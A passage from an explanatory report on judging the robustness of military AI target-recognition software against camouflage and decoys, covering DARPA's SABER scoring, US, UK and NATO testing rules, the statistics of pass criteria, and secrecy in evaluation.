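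The score rates the red team, not the system. DARPA acknowledges in its call that R "more directly measures the performance" of the government team. If that team finds a cheaper printer, R goes up even though the vehicle is as vulnerable as before. That is reasonable for a programme meant to build a good red team, but a buyer can't use R to choose between two drones unless the same team attacks both with the same tools, time and budget. Even then, T and C describe what an American team needs for an attack. An enemy may need much less, or may lack the necessary skills.

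Comparing the two exercises by their scores would be a mistake, because the organisers may change the weights between exercises and will set the scales for T and C separately for each one. Publishing P, T and C for every attack would be more useful, and would suit DARPA's stated purpose for the score, which is to reveal a range of trade-offs rather than a single best attack.

### Two contradictions in the slides

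Bastian's slides define P as N/B, where B is normal performance, but they define N inconsistently. One slide defines N as the system's performance under attack, while a table on the same slide uses the mission failure rate as N for the drone exercise. A stronger attack lowers N under the first definition but raises it under the second.

In the 20-mission example, the drone completed 18 missions against the plain truck, so B is 0.9. The next table uses the first set of weights, with T and C both at 0.5, and adds a stronger deception against which the drone completed only 6 missions.

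| Missions completed under attack | P from performance | R | P from failure rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.67 | 1.71 | 0.44 | 2.12 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.33 | 2.40 | 0.78 | 1.57 |

If P is calculated from the failure rate, the red team's score falls when its attack improves, which cannot be what DARPA intended. P would also be 1.11 if every mission failed, although the call limits it to between 0 and 1. The call, published on the day of the presentation, gives the definition to use, which is performance under attack divided by performance without it.

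The same slide calls 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk". But 1/R is the sum in brackets, which gets smaller as attacks become more damaging, faster and cheaper. In the earlier example, it falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as the red team improves, which would mean that better attackers put the vehicle at less risk. R does rise as attacks improve, but it is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't account for how likely an enemy is to try the attack or how much harm a failed mission would cause.

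Small trials also give imprecise results. If 18 of 20 missions are completed normally and 12 of 20 under attack, P is 0.67, but an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.98. Even if T and C are known exactly, R could be anywhere from about 1.35 to 2.10. The top of that range is 55 per cent above the bottom, so chance alone could mask the 40 per cent improvement that DARPA wants or produce a false one.

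### Status in 2026

DARPA had expected to start SABER in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a Lockheed Martin contract worth up to 4.7 million dollars, running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, and records 51 bids. BAE Systems' contract has the same award date, according to the official notice copied in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military and Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts its value at 3.9 million dollars. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, 4-million-dollar contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests.

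If the 24 months began on 1 February, the ground experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone experiments in March, May, August and November 2027. Three of the eight experiments may therefore already have taken place, but Kitware's later announcement could mean the schedule has slipped.

By early December 2026, DARPA had published no results. It may never publish the most useful ones, because everyone attending the experiments needs a Secret clearance or higher, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. The programme's web page, *SABER*, still describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown.

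## Judging a robustness claim and deciding whether a system passes

American rules require weapon developers to test against an enemy's countermeasures but set no minimum score. British and NATO rules don't set one either, so each project has to write its own pass criteria.

### What official rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and its definition of failure lists spoofing and decoys among the causes. The directive covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that only suggest targets to an operator, but not unarmed platforms. It therefore covers a recogniser on a strike drone but not the same software on an unarmed reconnaissance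 drone, even if an artillery crew fires at whatever the software reports.

The directive sets no pass mark. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and otherwise calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements. It does not allow a system to reach those levels simply by never engaging anything. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements.

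The directive's text may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the think tank CSIS. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Senate's draft defence bill also contains dozens of pages of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

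The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets more detailed requirements for operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled systems. Live fire tests, which assess whether a system survives attack and how much damage it does, must include "evasion", defined as deliberately deceiving an AI system. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never receive, with some examples unlike the training data. The manual leaves the required values to each project. It excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it may not cover a recogniser built on a vision-language model that writes its answers as text.

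The manual fills part of a gap that the National Academies identified in 2023. Their report found that the Air Force was at an early stage of using modern AI and had no standard, repeatable process for testing it, and recommended putting a senior officer or civilian in charge of improving AI testing. Since then, the Pentagon has written much of the missing process for all the services. The Department of the Air Force amended its *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) in February 2025 to follow the new Pentagon-wide instruction on operational testing.

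Even with a written process, test teams find it hard to generalise from particular tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output. The guidebook is advice, so it does not oblige anyone to test against deceptions, and it sets no pass mark.

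Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Developers must show that a system works across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases, and behaves safely outside them. The verification rules do not name enemy deception, so a project must list camouflage nets and decoys among the operating conditions for the tests to cover them. Requirements should include measures of acceptable performance, which each project chooses. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

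A British training card, *Principles into Practice*, tells developers to test against spoofing, manipulated data and conflicting signals, but it is meant to prompt discussion and is not binding. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI call for testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, but they do not specify tests against countermeasures.

| Document | Tests against countermeasures | Numerical minimum |
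|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Required for armed systems | None |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Required in live fire tests | None; set by project |
| Department of Defense, testing guidebook | Advice only | None |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 Part 1 | Not named in the verification rules | Set by project |
| NATO principles | Robustness testing in general terms | None |

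The lack of a common numerical threshold is defensible, because more errors are acceptable in a recogniser that cues an attentive analyst than in one that steers a drone without supervision. But a buyer cannot learn from the phrase "tested in accordance with Directive 3000.09" how often the system recognises a truck under a net.

### Writing the pass rule

A pass rule has to specify the threat, the conditions, the measure, the minimum value and the confidence. The following example for the Ural trucks uses invented numbers.

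| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Software version 4.2, on the drone that troops will use |
| Threat | Straight stripes, leaf-like swirls or a standard net, from an adversary with general knowledge only |
| Conditions | Trucks absent from the training data, at 300 to 500 metres, in daylight |
| Measure | Share of approaches on which the software tracks the truck without the operator's help |
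| Minimum value | 90 per cent for each deception separately |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |

The minimum should come from the mission. If a commander needs to find 90 per cent of trucks and can send two drones after each, a detection rate of 70 per cent per drone is enough if their errors are independent, because both would then miss only 9 per cent of the time. But two drones running the same software may both miss a truck under the same net, so the second adds much less protection against deception than against random faults.

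At a 95 per cent confidence level, a system whose true rate is no better than the minimum has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Testers must set every entry before they see any results, or they will be tempted to choose the range at which the system did well.

### How many trials a pass needs

The simplest plan allows no failures. If a system succeeds with probability *R* on each independent trial, the probability that it succeeds on all *n* trials is *R*ⁿ. For a true rate of 90 per cent, that is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, after 29 trials. A system at or below 90 per cent would therefore rarely get through 29 trials without a failure, and 29 successes support a claim of at least 90 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting 95 per cent takes 59 successes. In general, with confidence *C*, the number of trials is

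*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*), rounded up.

Testers can allow failures if they run more trials. The table gives the number needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| Reliability to support | No failures | Up to 1 failure | Up to 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

All the plans in a row give the buyer the same protection, but the longer ones are less likely to reject a good system. A recogniser that tracks the truck on 98 per cent of approaches has only a 56 per cent chance of passing 29 trials with no failures, but an 88 per cent chance of passing 61 trials with up to two. If test flights cost little compared with rejecting a good system, the longer plan is better.

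Switching plans halfway makes it easier for a poor system to pass. Suppose a system fails once in 29 trials, and the testers decide to continue to 46 and allow that one failure. A system with a true success rate of exactly 90 per cent could now pass with either no failures in 29 trials or one in 46, and its chance of passing would rise to about 7 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. Twenty-nine video frames of one truck do not count as 29 independent trials, for the reasons given in the section on measures, and neither do 29 approaches to the same badly fitted net.

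### One minimum for each threat

Suppose the rule had asked for 90 per cent on average, and the tests had gone as follows.

| Deception | Approaches | Truck tracked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stripes | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Leaf-like swirls | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| Net | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| All | 660 | 618 | 94% |

The system would pass comfortably, since even the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on the average is about 92 per cent. But an enemy who notices that trucks under nets survive will put nets on all of them, and the software will then miss nearly half. The average applies to an enemy who puts nets on one truck in eleven, as the testers did. A supplier could raise the average further just by paying for more flights over striped trucks.

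Setting a separate minimum for each deception prevents this, and the testers do not have to raise the confidence level because there are three tests. A system that falls short on nets has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the net test, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all three. However, a good system is more likely to fail by bad luck, because it has three chances to do so. The recogniser that succeeds 98 per cent of the time against every deception would pass all three tests only 17 per cent of the time with 29 trials per test, but 67 per cent of the time with 61.

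The same reasoning applies to conditions. Few projects can run 29 approaches in every combination of range, angle and light, so they have to decide which combinations the enemy could bring about and set a separate minimum for those. For example, an enemy can move trucks at dusk but cannot choose the drone's altitude.

### Who pays for a false report

The rule so far limits only misses, so a system could satisfy it by reporting every vehicle on the road. When the software misses a real truck, or reports a decoy and a drone is wasted on it, the loss falls on the army that bought the software. But when it reports a civilian bus as a military truck, the passengers may be harmed, and they have no say in the pass rule. A buyer who considers only the army's losses will therefore tend to accept too many false reports of this kind.

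The operator may catch the error, but people make such mistakes too. In the commentary *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a veteran of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for keeping human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, but the title is a reminder that this judgment can fail.

Decoys and civilian vehicles need separate limits. Otherwise, good results on inflatable tanks could offset bad results on buses, just as good results on stripes offset bad results on nets in the average.

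Showing that false reports are rare takes many more trials than showing that detections are common. If the software checks 59 civilian vehicles and reports none as military, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 5 per cent, or 50 a day on a road that carries 1,000 civilian vehicles daily. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 different vehicles with no false reports. Because these trials involve no deception, most of the vehicles can come from ordinary traffic footage, provided testers use the drone's own camera and the range and threshold in the rule.

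### Reading a claim of "95% robust"

A supplier's brochure might read, "Our recogniser is 95% robust to camouflage, as 2,000 test images show." The first column below lists what a usable test report would contain, and the second lists the questions that the brochure leaves unanswered.

| Item in a usable report | Question the brochure leaves open |
|---|---|
| System version | Is this the software on sale, with the same threshold and compressed to run on the drone's own chip? |
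| Training exposure | Did the training images include the same nets or paint? |
| Threat | What could the simulated adversary change, and what did they know about the software? |
| Clean control | How often did the software recognise the same vehicles without camouflage? |
| Counts by condition | How many images came from each range, angle, sensor and type of camouflage, and how many succeeded? |
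| Intervals | How many different vehicles do the 2,000 images show, and how uncertain is the 95 per cent? |
| Failed attacks | Which deceptions had no effect, and how hard did the testers try to improve them? |
| Untested cases | Did anyone test at night, in snow or against decoys? |

A robustness figure of 95 per cent is ambiguous. It could mean that the software recognised 95 per cent of the camouflaged vehicles. It could also mean that the software kept 95 per cent of its clean accuracy, so that if it recognised 60 per cent of plain vehicles, it would recognise 57 per cent of camouflaged ones. Or it could mean that 19 of 20 camouflage patterns had no effect, in which case an enemy only needs to find the one that does.

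Suppliers often leave out failed attacks because they look like non-events, but a reader needs them to judge whether the attackers were competent.

The brochure could have given most of this in a few lines, as in this invented example. Version 4.2, trained without any netted vehicles, was tested on 120 trucks, with one daylight approach to each truck in each state at 300 to 500 metres. It tracked 112 of them when plain (95 per cent interval 87 to 97 per cent) and 84 under standard nets (61 to 77 per cent). Three patterns computed on a surrogate model had no measurable effect. Nobody tested the system at night, in snow or against decoys. These results look worse than "95% robust", but a buyer could compare them with the pass rule, which this system fails.

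Official paperwork covers part of the list. The Department of Defense manual requires "model cards", which describe a model's intended use, limitations and measured performance, and "data cards", which describe how developers collected and used the data. Neither definition includes attacks that failed, so a contract should explicitly require developers to report them.

### When a result expires

Some of the evidence from a test lapses whenever the software, the sensor, the theatre or the enemy's deceptions change.

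New software is the most common reason to retest. Suppose developers retrain a recogniser on striped trucks, and its accuracy on them rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Its accuracy on trucks under nets might fall from 85 to 70 per cent, because training on new examples can overwrite what a network learned earlier. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. A model that has not been retrained may also need another test if engineers compress it for a smaller chip, since compression can push borderline scores below the threshold.

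Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a system on new data. This is sensible when an enemy keeps changing its paint, but every quick update produces a system that nobody has fully tested. A practical compromise is to keep a fixed set of recorded images, including the deceptions that degraded performance most in earlier tests, and run every new version on it within hours. If the new version still performs well, troops can use it while field tests continue. Testers have to keep these images sequestered too.

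Testers should repeat nearly all the tests when a system gets a new sensor, because a deception that fails against one camera may work against another with lower resolution. When an army moves a system to a new theatre, testers should run the clean control first, in case the recogniser already performs poorly on undisguised vehicles there, for example because of snow.

When an enemy adopts a new camouflage pattern, the old test results remain valid for the old patterns but may no longer matter. Under the Department of Defense directive, weapons that need senior approval must go through the review again if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those originally considered. The directive does not define "substantially", so a project could set a trigger in advance, such as "any deception seen on more than five enemy vehicles that is absent from the test set".

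The speed of testing also matters. RAND estimated that a defender who notices a deception needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure. At ten approaches a day, 29 trials take three days and fit within that time, while 299 take a month. A modest claim about the paint now on the trucks may be more useful than a precise one about last season's paint. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, recommended testing and assessing threats continuously, including during training and operations. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert also argue in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that new capabilities now arrive faster than a purchasing system designed around hardware can handle. Schmidt signed the manual on AI testing as the Pentagon's director of operational testing.

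A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop because a new enemy pattern can trigger a retest only after somebody notices it. If the pattern works, the software does not report the trucks that carry it, and the drone's log looks the same as it would for an empty road.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Evaluators have good reasons to keep test deceptions secret. A supplier who knows the exact patterns can train a system on them and pass without improving how it handles new ones. An enemy who obtains the results for each condition learns which deception works best and at what range, without running its own tests. Even a short public statement that a system passed against stripes but failed against nets would help an enemy choose how to hide its trucks.

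Openness matters because the people who know the results often have reasons to like them. The supplier wants the sale, the project office wants to stay on schedule, and neither gains by pointing out a missing control. Outsiders find such faults when they can see the work. Anyone can tell that the trial of the film-wrapped Peugeot lacked a car in ordinary camouflage, because the researchers published their method. Readers can also see the contradictory definitions in DARPA's published slides for its SABER field trials. By contrast, the public knows that the Air Force recogniser was right about 25 per cent of the time only because a general mentioned it in a talk.

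Secrecy can also hide the standard a system must meet. The public version of JSP 936 replaces references to internal policies with a placeholder. According to *Supporting Resources*, a British page for AI developers, the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing risks, is not available to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check what a British system had to do to pass, or whether it did so.

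Testers can avoid much of this conflict by treating the method and the patterns separately. Publishing the measures, the number of vehicles, the use of controls and the structure of the pass rule gives an enemy little help, and it lets statisticians spot a test that counts frames as trials. The patterns, the results by condition and the list of successful attacks can stay classified, as long as evaluators with clearance and no stake in the sale can examine them. Before the trial, testers can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set, a short code computed from the files that reveals practically nothing about their contents. The code changes if anyone alters the files, so an inspector can later confirm that nobody swapped the hard images for easy ones.

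Cleared evaluators are a weaker check than open publication, because they are few and often depend on the same ministry for their next contract. An army could partly compensate by releasing old patterns and results once the enemy has abandoned the deception and the software has changed. The delay would protect current systems, and researchers could still check whether earlier passes had predicted performance in the field.
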